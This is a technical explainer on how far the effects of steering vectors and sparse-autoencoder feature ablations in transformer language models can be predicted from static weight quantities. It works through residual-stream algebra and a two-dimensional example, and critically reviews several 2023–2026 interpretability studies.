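# Predicting the Behavioral Effect of an Activation Intervention from Weights Alone

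## What is predicted, and what the weights contain

An activation intervention changes a language model's internal state while the model is processing text, without changing its stored parameters, the weights. The experimenter adds a vector to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, or removes or rescales one that is already there, and this changes what the model writes. Researchers have used such interventions to switch off refusals, to reduce flattery and invented facts, and to test whether an internal component does what they think it does. The reliable way to find out what a vector does is to insert it and look at the output. That takes a lot of computation when there are tens of thousands of candidate vectors, dozens of layers and a range of strengths to try, so researchers are interested in predicting the effect from the weights alone.

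In a trivial sense, the weights determine all of a model's behavior, because together with a prompt they fix the probability of every next token. The more useful question is how much of an intervention's effect can be predicted from static quantities, which are numbers computed from the stored weights without running the model on any text. Static quantities take little compute and are the same for every prompt. An intervention's effect usually varies from prompt to prompt, so static quantities alone cannot fully predict it.

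### The stream, the layers and the interventions

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply the sum of the original token embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. With x for the stream and N for a normalisation step, one layer performs two updates:

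x ← x + Attention(N(x))

x ← x + MLP(N(x))

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix U with one row uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary. The product uₜ · N(x) is the logit of token t, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Without the final normalisation, the readout from the last layer would be linear. Standard LayerNorm computes N(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are learned vectors. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction of μ. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that an analyst can fold the mean subtraction, γ and β into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division by σ cannot be folded in this way, because σ depends on the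 stream and therefore on the prompt. From here on, U is the unembedding after this folding.

Steering means adding a chosen direction d to the stream at a chosen strength α, so that x becomes x + αd. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a common recipe for d, which averages the stream over text that shows some trait and subtracts the average over text that does not. Another supply of directions comes from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands:

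zᵢ = f(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + constant

Each entry i is a feature. Its encoder vector eᵢ reads from the stream and determines how strongly the feature fires, and the feature writes its decoder vector dᵢ back to the stream. The function f sets most of the zᵢ to zero on any given input.

Ablation removes a contribution instead of adding one. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ablate a feature by setting zᵢ to zero, which is equivalent to subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the stream once. Ablating to zero is therefore steering with α = −zᵢ, except that the strength is set by the feature's activation on the prompt rather than chosen by the experimenter. Other experimenters replace zᵢ with the feature's average value or its value on a different prompt.

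SAE training fits a feature's encoder and decoder weights to recorded activations, so a calculation on decoder vectors needs no text only because someone has already run the model on a great deal of it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a related dictionary, one that predicts an MLP's output from its input, on about 1.64 billion activation samples, for a transformer with only 2.9 million parameters. "Weights only" therefore describes the information used to make a forecast once the dictionary exists. The unembedding and the model's own neurons require no data beyond the model's ordinary training.

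### Four static quantities

Nearly all the weight-based forecasts use one of the following numbers or a statistic built from them.

| Static quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | uₜ · d, for every token t | Change in each logit per unit of d, if no later layer responded |
| Decoder norm | ‖d‖ = √(d · d) | How far one unit of the feature moves the stream |
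| Cosine between decoder vectors | dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖) | How nearly two features write in the same direction |
| Write–read product | r · w | How strongly a component with read vector r picks up what another writes along w |

All of these are built from inner products. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Setting normalisation aside, they note that the model would behave exactly as before if one rotated the stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A single entry of d therefore means nothing by itself, but rotation preserves the inner products of d with itself and with other vectors in the same space.

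The vocabulary projection is the quantity closest to a forecast of output. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) note in *Query Lens* that a feature's activation only rescales its projected scores, so the ranking of tokens is the same however strongly the feature fires. The logit lens is the same multiplication with a recorded hidden state in place of d. Liu and Deng apply the final normalisation to the decoder vector before multiplying. In the RMSNorm models they study, once γ is folded into U, this changes the overall size of the scores but not their order.

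Adding αd moves the stream a distance α‖d‖, so two experiments at the same α are comparable only if their directions have the same length. In a dictionary whose f is a plain ReLU (the function that returns zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise), halving a decoder vector and doubling the matching encoder weights and bias leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The length of a decoder vector therefore depends on the conventions of the training run as well as on the model.

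Elhage and colleagues call the write–read product a virtual weight, since it acts like a connection between two layers however many layers separate them. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature. Liu and Deng also multiply decoder vectors by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer, which determine where each position draws information from. A feature can have a large product with these matrices even if its vocabulary projection shows no recognisable tokens.

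A virtual weight can be a correct coefficient and still be irrelevant to behaviour. Turner and colleagues demonstrate this in a one-layer transformer with no normalisation, where every path from an input token to a logit is a fixed product of matrices. Their model can predict the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" along the direct path is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. Other paths outweigh it, and its measured effect on the output distribution is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". The small effect it does have makes predictions worse. But for a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights are to the leading bytes of Chinese characters, so size alone does not separate useful connections from accidental ones. When the researchers pruned the model,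 removing weights in order of measured effect worked far better than removing them in order of size, for all but one kind of weight. Measuring the effect took roughly 537 million tokens of text.

### The direct term and the response of later layers

Let h be the state of the stream after layer l, and add αd to it. Every later block adds something of its own. Write R(α) for the sum of everything the later blocks add when the steering strength is α; R(0) is then what they add on the same prompt without steering. Residual connections carry h and αd forward unaltered, so the last layer ends with h + αd + R(α), and the logits are

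y(α) = U N(h + αd + R(α)).

This is the form that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive. To see its structure, leave out N for a moment and subtract the unsteered run:

y(α) − y(0) = αUd + U[R(α) − R(0)].

The term αUd is the direct effect, the strength multiplied by the vocabulary projection. It depends only on the weights and the experimenter's choice of α. The remaining term is the indirect effect, the further change caused by later layers responding to the altered stream. It depends on h, the streams at other token positions, and α, and is generally not proportional to α.

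The indirect term combines many responses. A shift in the residual stream changes the attention queries, keys and values and the MLP outputs all at once. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) makes this point to explain why its method steers only the queries, where a shift adds a single closed-form term to the attention scores. Each later block also receives the changes made by earlier blocks. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in later layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Both the direct and indirect terms can matter even very late in a network. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a steering vector at the penultimate layer of a mathematics model worked partly through the unembedding and partly through the one remaining MLP.

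When α is small enough, one can replace the indirect term with its derivative, which turns the later layers into a product of Jacobian matrices. The vocabulary projection keeps only the identity part of that product.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A small model shows how the two terms can disagree. Suppose the model has no normalisation and its stream has two dimensions, which the unembedding reads directly as the logits of "hot" and "cold". The steering direction is d = (1, 0), so its vocabulary projection promotes "hot" and has no effect on "cold". The only later neuron takes the first coordinate minus 1, applies a ReLU, and adds (−3, 1) times the result to the stream.

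| State before steering | α | Neuron's activation after steering | Direct effect (hot, cold) | Indirect effect (hot, cold) | Total change (hot, cold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | (2, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

From the state (0, 0), steering at α = 0.5 raises "hot" by 0.5, as the projection predicts. At α = 2, the first coordinate reaches 2, the neuron fires with activation 1, and the final stream is (−1, 1), so "hot" falls by 1 and "cold" rises by 1. From (−2, 0), steering at α = 2 does not activate the neuron, and "hot" rises by 2. Whether steering raises or lowers "hot", the token that the direction promotes, therefore depends on both the strength and the context.

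Starting from (0, 0), the gain in "hot" is α up to α = 1 and 3 − 2α after that, so it peaks at α = 1, falls to zero at α = 1.5 and is negative beyond that. Starting from (−2, 0), the gain peaks at α = 3 and falls to zero at α = 4.5.

The weights fully specify this neuron. Its read vector has a dot product of 1 with d, and its write vector projects to −3 on "hot" and +1 on "cold", so an analyst can work out that once the neuron is firing, each further unit of α lowers "hot" by 2 and raises "cold" by 1. The cosine between its read and write vectors is about −0.95. Elhage and colleagues found neurons with strongly negative cosines in real models and suggested that they may remove information from the stream. The weights do not determine the starting value of the first coordinate, so an analyst cannot tell from them alone whether a push of 2 will cross the threshold. A derivative at (0, 0) does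 not help much either. It gives a gain of 1 in "hot" per unit of steering, but this rate holds only up to α = 1, and the derivative does not show that limit.

Removing the direction has the opposite effect to adding it. If a feature had written (2, 0) into an otherwise empty stream, ablating the feature would raise "hot" by 1, even though the feature promotes that token.

### Normalisation, and two places where the projection is exact

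If one steers after the last layer, no later block remains and R vanishes. What is left is a linear readout with a division in the way. Let σ(α) be the standard deviation of the steered stream, h + αd. Then

y(α) − y(0) = (α/σ(α)) Ud + (1/σ(α) − 1/σ(0)) Uh.

The part containing Ud is the vocabulary projection divided by a number that varies with the prompt, which changes its size but not the order of the tokens. The part containing Uh rescales the logits the prompt had already produced, and it appears whenever the added vector changes the overall spread of the stream. After the last layer, the projection is therefore exact apart from these two effects of normalisation. Some neurons appear to have much of their effect by rescaling the existing logits, including GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which Baroni and colleagues found to be inactive once they had removed the model's normalisation.

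The projection becomes exact again as α goes to infinity. Each later block reads a normalised stream, so its output stays bounded however large α becomes, and αd eventually outweighs every other term. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the steered logits then tend to U N(d), whatever the prompt. Apart from notation, this is the formula Liu and Deng use for a feature's output tokens, so their static score describes the model's behaviour under unlimited steering. Strong steering did favour relevant tokens in the models that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested, where the ten most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector at α = 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". But a model whose output no longer depends on the prompt is of little use, and practical steering uses a much smaller α, at which h, αd and R(α) all affect the output. The two-dimensional example has no such limit,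 because its neuron's output can keep growing with α.

### Direct logit attribution needs a recording

Direct logit attribution is easy to mistake for a static quantity, since it too multiplies something by the unembedding. It measures the part of a logit that comes straight from one component's output on a particular prompt. For a component that adds the vector c to the stream, the attribution to token t is (uₜ · c)/σ, with σ recorded from that run. If the component is an SAE feature, c equals zᵢdᵢ and the formula splits:

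attribution to t = (zᵢ/σ) × (uₜ · dᵢ).

The right-hand factor is the vocabulary projection and comes from the weights. The left-hand factor consists of two recorded numbers and determines whether the feature contributes anything on this prompt. Even less can be known in advance about an attention head's contribution, because its output mixes information from other positions and has no fixed direction.

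Freezing σ at its recorded value also makes the attribution an approximation, because the true direct effect is the difference between the logits with and without c in the final stream, and removing c changes σ. Baroni and colleagues measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. On average, the attribution missed the direct effect by 49 percent of that effect's typical size (95 percent interval, 30 to 66). The error was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation. However, in an earlier study of how the same model compares numbers, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), the logit-lens results and measured direct effects were largely similar and differed only in magnitude. The findings are compatible if normalisation mostly distorts the size of an effect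 and leaves its pattern intact. In that case, a forecast of which tokens go up may be accurate even if a forecast of how far they go up is not. Both studies compared the attribution only with the direct effect, so neither shows how later layers respond.

### What a forecast may use, and what it may target

Two forecasts can both look like readings of a model's internals and yet draw on very different amounts of information. In rough order of cost, a forecast may use:

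- the weights alone, as in Liu and Deng's projections;
- recorded activations, which show how strongly a feature fires, what σ was, and which state the intervention starts from;
- derivatives, which show how later layers respond to a small change. Lee and colleagues evaluate them on a reference input, while the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages them over a thousand prompts;
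- one steered forward pass, in which the experimenter adds the direction on a single prompt and reads the next-token scores;
- full generation, in which the model writes whole answers under steering. By then the forecast is a small-scale version of the experiment it was supposed to replace.

A prediction can be static even if testing it requires running the model on text. Liu and Deng, for example, compute their token predictions without any text, then test them by ablating each feature on the prompt that activates it most.

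Forecasts also differ in what they target. The narrowest target is the change in a next-token logit, which the formulas above describe. A token's probability can fall even while its logit rises. If there are no later layers and no normalisation, so that only the projection to logits matters, the steered probability of token t is proportional to its original probability times exp(α uₜ · d). It rises with α only while the token's score, uₜ · d, exceeds the average score weighted by the current probabilities, and that average grows with α. For example, suppose three tokens start at 1, 9 and 90 percent and have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The middle token's probability peaks at about 32 percent near α = 2.25 and is below 6 percent at α = 5, although its logit rises throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall in this way in an idealised model, and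 they observe the same pattern in real models.

A looser target is which tokens the intervention promotes most, regardless of the size of the increase. Lee and colleagues score their method on this target. An intervention can also have side effects on text it was never meant to change. One measure of these is the rise in cross-entropy, the model's average prediction error, on ordinary web text. In the idealised model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, this rise is proportional to α² when α is near zero. The coefficient is a variance across the tokens the model was already likely to produce, so even in this idealised case, predicting the rise requires the model's own probabilities as well as its weights.

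Users usually care about the text itself, as judged by a person or another model. For each strength α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had a second language model judge whether each completion showed the intended trait. The share that did usually followed an S-shaped curve as α increased. In the exceptions, punctuation marks sometimes replaced the trait's own words as the most likely next token, and the output degenerated.

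## Tokens read from a feature's weights, checked by removing the feature

The forecast that takes the least compute for an SAE feature is the list of tokens that score highest in its vocabulary projection. Researchers have read features this way for almost as long as they have trained SAEs on language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted features from the MLP of a one-layer transformer. Only the readout follows that MLP, so the projection describes a feature's whole effect on the next-token logits, apart from any normalisation. In a deeper model, the projection leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

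Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the logit lens to a deeper model, using features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. For most features, the scores across the vocabulary formed a rough bell curve with a few outliers, which often shared a theme. Other features divided the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that lack an initial space. Bloom and Lin also borrowed a test from genetics that measures whether a feature ranks a prepared set of tokens unusually high. The test identified a feature for verbs ending in "-ing" and exposed some errors by the software that had labelled the verbs, such as counting "Viking" as a verb. They warned that a feature's direct contribution to the logits is not its whole effect, and left measuring the difference for future work. An informal post on the small model Pythia-70M, *really strong features found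 in residual stream*, reported both the projection and ablation results. It described the ablation effects as intuitive and strong, but did not yet compare them with a baseline.

Liu and Deng added the baseline and worked at a much larger scale. They analysed 100 public SAEs, one for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE had about 16,000 features for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama.

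### Two projections and three criteria

Let wₜ be the embedding of token t, the vector that enters the stream when the model reads t. Liu and Deng compute two lists of scores for a feature with encoder vector e and decoder vector d:

encoder–embedding: e · wₜ

decoder–unembedding: uₜ · N(d)

The first list predicts which tokens activate the feature, and the second predicts which tokens the feature promotes. The lists would be redundant if e and d pointed the same way and the model used one matrix for both w and u. In practice, e and d differ. Their average cosine is about 0.8 in the Gemma-2-9B dictionaries, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and it is lower throughout Llama. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers an explanation. If features were orthogonal, the best direction for detecting a feature would be the direction it writes. When features overlap,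 the encoder direction has to differ from the decoder direction to avoid responding to neighbouring features. In that study, the features with the closest neighbours had the lowest encoder–decoder cosines.

Any decoder vector yields a list of ten top tokens, even if its direction is meaningless, so Liu and Deng needed a rule for deciding when a list is coherent. They chose three criteria from 23 candidates and call a feature semantic if it meets all three.

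| Criterion | Computed from | Gemma-2-9B cut-off | Llama-3.1-8B cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar spelling | Top 10 tokens | Above 0.195 | Above 0.154 |
| Cosine between the tokens' embeddings | Top 10 tokens | Above 0.332 | Above 0.092 |
| Entropy | Softmax over the top 100 scores | Below 0.550 | Below 2.911 |

The spelling score for two tokens is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other and n is the length of the longer token. "http" and "https" are one edit apart, so they score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Entropy is low when a few tokens dominate the list. Each cut-off in the table is the median across all features at one layer, about two thirds of the way up the model. Liu and Deng use the same cut-offs at all the other layers.

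"Semantic" therefore means something different in each model. An entropy of 0.550 is equivalent to an even split among 1.7 tokens, and 2.911 to an even split among 18. The encoder-side cut-offs all lie between 4.597 and 4.605, which is the maximum for 100 tokens, so the entropy criterion still ranks the features but no longer identifies lists that a few tokens dominate. This is probably because the encoder formula has no normalisation step, and entropy depends on the overall size of the scores, whereas the other two criteria depend only on which tokens score highest.

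Liu and Deng checked their criteria by showing the top five tokens of each sampled feature to a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asking whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the criteria well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.80 and 0.87. But the sample contained only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three, so it left out features that failed only one or two. For example, a feature that promotes "cat", "gato" and "chat" could fail on spelling alone, even though it would count as coherent under the judge's instructions. Some features that Liu and Deng class as non-semantic may therefore have readable token lists.

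### Pass rates by depth

Averaged over layers, 24 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B pass on the decoder side. The rate is high in the early layers (44 percent at layer 5 of the 9B model), drops in the middle and rises again towards the output. In Llama-3.1-8B it starts near zero and rises to over half at the last layer, averaging 21 percent.

The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on using the median as the cut-off. When Liu and Deng moved all three cut-offs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the average for Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5 to 10.0 percent. The shape of the curve changed much less. Across that range, the decoder-side ranking of layers by pass rate correlated at 0.95 or higher with the original ranking in all three models.

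Gemma and Llama differ in the early layers because Gemma ties its embeddings, using a single matrix for both wₜ and uₜ. Early in the network, the stream is close to the embedding of the current token, so a feature that helps to reconstruct the stream after "cat" will write something close to the embedding of "cat". In a tied model, this vector also scores "cat" as the next token, so "cat" comes out near the top of the feature's projection even though "cat" rarely follows "cat". Llama has separate matrices, so there is no particular reason for the same kind of feature to align with the unembedding. On the encoder side, features in Llama's early layers do pass at a high rate, but the rate becomes negligible after about the first third of the network. Around layer 13, fewer than 3 percent of features pass on either side.

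The left arm of Gemma's U therefore probably reflects, in large part, recognition of the current token. Liu and Deng make a similar point about early features, though they still count them in their main finding that a quarter of features directly predict output tokens. Bloom and Lin had already encountered the problem in GPT-2 Small, which also has tied embeddings. One of their features projected to girls' names and fired most strongly on the second half of a split name, such as the "ole" in "Carole", and they could not tell whether it was predicting a name or recognizing one.

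### Removing the flagged features

To test the decoder-side projection, Liu and Deng drew 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B, excluding those with the shortest decoder vectors. For each feature, they took the prompt that activates it most strongly and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the feature to zero and measured the change in the next-token logit of its top projected token.

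Where possible, each flagged feature had a baseline partner from the same layer. The partner failed all three criteria, had a decoder norm within 5 percent of the flagged feature's, and fired on the same prompt at the same position. Between 51 and 99 of the 100 features had a partner, with the fewest in Llama's last layers. Selected results follow.

| Model and layer | Pairs | Median logit change, flagged | Median logit change, baseline | Pairs where flagged is larger |
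|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 62 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the flagged feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. Its median logit change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature in the pair. With the other logits held fixed, a change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200. Some of these effects pass through more than thirty later layers, and medians this large at layer 5 would be hard to explain if those layers routinely cancelled what a feature writes.

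The baseline comparison is weaker than it looks because Liu and Deng scored both features on the flagged feature's top token. The baseline feature has a different decoder vector, so there is no reason to expect it to affect that token. A fairer test would also have scored the baseline feature on its own top token. The result shows that a feature affects its own top token more than an unrelated feature does, but not that features with coherent token lists are more predictable than those with incoherent ones.

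Liu and Deng also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token distributions before and after removal, which favours neither feature's token. Its median is 0.016 to 0.38 for flagged features and at most 0.005 for the baselines. But the baselines are matched on decoder norm and not on activation, and removing a feature shifts the residual stream by the product of the two. Each flagged feature is at its highest recorded activation, while its baseline only has to be active. For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. At that rate, flagged activations 4 to 28 times as strong as the baselines' would be enough to produce the gaps between the medians, even if the features did not differ in kind. Activation gaps that large seem plausible given how Liu and Deng picked the prompts.

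Another difficulty is that Liu and Deng report the absolute change in a token's logit. Removing a feature that promotes the token should lower the logit, but their test counts a rise as much as a fall. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing a feature raised the logit of the token it promoted, and this test would count that rise as an effect. The ambiguity matters most in Gemma's early layers, where the top token may be the word the model has just read and later layers may well suppress it.

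Even a correct forecast for one logit may be of little use in predicting the output. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, removing a flagged feature changed its token's logit by a median of 0.99, but the median KL divergence was only 0.016. If a token's probability is one in ten thousand, it can rise or fall by a factor of 2.7 with little effect on what the model writes.

The experiment also tests only removal, at a single strength, on the prompt where the feature is most active. Adding the same direction to a prompt where the feature is inactive starts from a different state and may push the residual stream well outside its usual range. Whether a feature's projection is readable also doesn't reliably predict how well the feature steers the model.

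### Forecasts of attention

Roughly three quarters of features fail the criteria for a coherent list, and Liu and Deng suspected that many of them work by directing attention. They tested this idea with write–read products. For head h in the next layer, they multiply each normalised decoder vector by the head's query matrix to get qᵢ and by its key matrix to get kᵢ. For every pair of features they then compute

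sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √(head dimension).

If we ignore normalisation and the SAE's reconstruction error, an attention head's score for a pair of positions is the sum of zᵢz′ⱼsᵢⱼ over all pairs of features, plus bias terms, where z holds the feature activations at the query position and z′ those at the key position. Every sᵢⱼ can be computed from the weights, but finding the activations requires running the model.

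Liu and Deng turn the scores into a forecast by simulating attention over the whole dictionary, applying softmax to each feature's scores against all the others. A feature is a "query specialist" if its ten largest attention shares add up to more than 0.95 in at least one head. It is a "key hub" if the ten largest shares it receives in some head average more than 0.25. In Gemma-2-9B, 54 percent of features are query specialists and 6 percent are key hubs, compared with 10 percent and 0.9 percent in Llama. Both kinds are most common in roughly the middle layers, where coherent token lists are scarcest. In Gemma, and in Llama's later layers, semantic features tend to have somewhat lower attention scores than the rest, though the two groups overlap heavily. In Llama's early layers the order reverses, and the features that recognise input tokens have the higher scores.

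The simulation differs from the computation in a running model. Real attention divides its weight among the positions in a prompt, and only a limited number of features are active at each position. In the simulation, every feature competes with 16,000 or 32,000 others. The formula also omits the rotary encoding that both models use to adjust queries and keys for the distance between positions. Liu and Deng attribute Llama's low rates partly to the size of its dictionary. A larger dictionary adds competitors, and it may also split one direction across several features, each with a fraction of the original score. Their derivation of this second effect leaves out normalisation, but the normalisation they apply in practice would restore a scaled-down copy to full size, so splitting would lower the scores only if the parts pointed in different directions.

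The ablations nevertheless strongly supported the forecast. For query specialists, Liu and Deng removed the feature at its peak and measured the KL divergence between the old and new attention patterns at that position, in the head identified from the weights. The median was 0.010 to 0.25, compared with 0.00004 to 0.0017 for norm-matched baselines, and the flagged feature had the larger effect in 93 to 100 percent of pairs. For key hubs, they kept the rest of the prompt and measured the change in attention from later positions to the hub. The median change was 0.0001 to 0.003, which is small because the measure averages over dozens of later positions. The change was larger than the baseline's in 88 to 98 percent of pairs.

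The pairs are again not matched on activation, and the key-hub result again ignores the sign of the change, although the forecast implies that attention should fall. Both features in a pair are scored in the head chosen for the flagged one. Comparing heads for the same feature would have tested whether the weights can identify the head that the feature influences most, which is the more distinctive part of the forecast. A change in the next layer's attention may also alter the output a great deal or hardly at all, and these products do not extend far enough through the model to predict which.

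### The same feature on many prompts

A static projection gives the same prediction for every prompt, so it is most likely to fail when a feature's effect varies between prompts, and testing one prompt per feature can't detect this. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes across the whole vocabulary. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, treats the changes as a cloud of vectors, one for each context, and classifies the cloud's shape.

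For each context c, Hoang and colleagues run the model twice from layer 12 onwards, once on the SAE's full reconstruction of the stream and once on the reconstruction without the feature. The difference in logits is the effect vector Δ(c). They scale every effect vector to length 1 and compute C, the average cosine over all pairs of contexts. If later layers did not respond and normalisation changed only the scale, every Δ(c) would be a positive multiple of −Ud, and C would equal 1. The vocabulary projection therefore in effect predicts that C is 1 for every feature. Hoang and colleagues say that a feature has a single consistent direction, a "directed ray", when C is at least 0.80 and one axis accounts for most of the variation. If a feature does not meet both conditions, they look for weaker kinds of order, such as effects that flip sign along one axis or stay within a few dimensions.

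The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs of about 65,000 features each, which differ in how they keep most activations at zero. One group of features came from a task about facts. Copying these features from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris helps make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the city's other attributes. Such "value-like" features ought to be the best candidates for a fixed effect, since the information they carry does not depend on the prompt.

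| SAE | Value-like features with at least 8 usable contexts | Single consistent direction | Some other low-dimensional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Only 25 of 10,632 features had a consistent direction. The other group consisted of "pointer-like" features, which were active in at least 90 percent of examples of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, applying an invented rule or translating. Of 239 selections (a feature chosen for two tasks counts twice), 3 had a consistent direction and 3 more had effects confined to a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature involved in copying has to make "apple" more likely on one prompt and "car" on another, so it could hardly have a fixed effect on the vocabulary.

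Removing nine pointer-like features of the TopK SAE together cut accuracy on one task from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine others with similar activation left it at 94 percent on average. The pointer-like features are therefore important, but a list of tokens is the wrong format for describing their importance.

The two studies contradict each other less than their headline numbers suggest, because a consistent direction is a much stricter requirement than an effect on one token. Suppose that half of the squared length of every effect vector lies along a shared direction and the other half is unrelated from one prompt to the next. Then C is 0.5 and the feature fails, even though removing it could lower the same top token every time. Some of the variation may also come from the final normalisation, since removing a feature rescales the logits each prompt had already produced. For nearly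 all the features that Hoang and colleagues examined, their results still rule out using Ud to forecast the full change in the logits.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the features Liu and Deng flagged. Hoang and colleagues chose features by task, regardless of whether their projections were coherent, and layer 12 is in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, where few projections are coherent. Features near the output have fewer layers after them that can change their effects. Neither study measures how often removing a feature with a coherent token list lowers the top token's logit across many ordinary prompts, including those where the feature fires only weakly.

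## The same tokens as a guide to steering

Steering is a harder test of a feature's token list than removal is, because the experimenter usually adds the feature to prompts on which it would not fire. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) ran this test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Many features with coherent lists never made the model write the listed words. Arad and colleagues kept the lists but added a short trial run to find out which ones to trust.

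### Two scores built on one list

Let L be the 20 tokens with the highest scores in a feature's vocabulary projection, U N(d). The input score compares L with the tokens that activate the feature. For each feature, Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and noted the token in each sentence on which the feature fired most strongly. If T is the set of these tokens, then

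input score = (number of tokens in both T and L) / (number of tokens in T).

An input feature is one with a high input score, which means that it fires on the same words it projects to.

The output score measures whether steering makes the tokens in L more likely. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the most likely next token in L. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

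P = (1 − r/V) p

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered).

An output feature is one with a high output score. On a neutral prompt, the unsteered term in the score is close to zero, so in practice one steered forward pass is enough to estimate the score.

The rank factor makes almost no difference to the output score. If a token has rank r and probability p, then r tokens, including itself, have probability p or more, so rp cannot exceed 1. The factor therefore lowers P by at most 1/V, or about 0.000004 for Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. The output score is approximately the probability that steering gives to the most likely of the 20 candidates, minus the candidates' probability before steering.

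The output score therefore can't be computed from the weights alone, because the weights give the candidate tokens but the forecast requires a trial run. The trial took Arad and colleagues about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or roughly 27 hours for a dictionary of 16,000 features, whereas a single matrix multiplication gives the token lists for the whole dictionary. The input score requires recorded activations but no steering.

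### A detector of "primary" and a promoter of "hair"

Arad and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two features, both steered from the opening "She saw a".

| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Top projected tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text at moderate strength | A teacher "responsible for teaching her son" | A girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess" |
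| Text at high strength | "school" over and over, with an occasional "primary" | "hair" over and over |

The layer-8 feature registers that the current word is "primary". It projects to "primary" because Gemma ties its embeddings. Later layers use this information to predict the next word, which is often "school". Steering therefore raises "primary" directly, but raises "school" by more indirectly, through the later layers. The layer-22 feature has an input score of zero, so it fires most strongly on words outside its own list, presumably words that often come before "hair". It already encodes a prediction, and few layers remain to change it.

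If steering strength increased without limit, the projected tokens would dominate the output in both cases, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved. The repetition of "school" shows that steering can ruin the text well before that limit.

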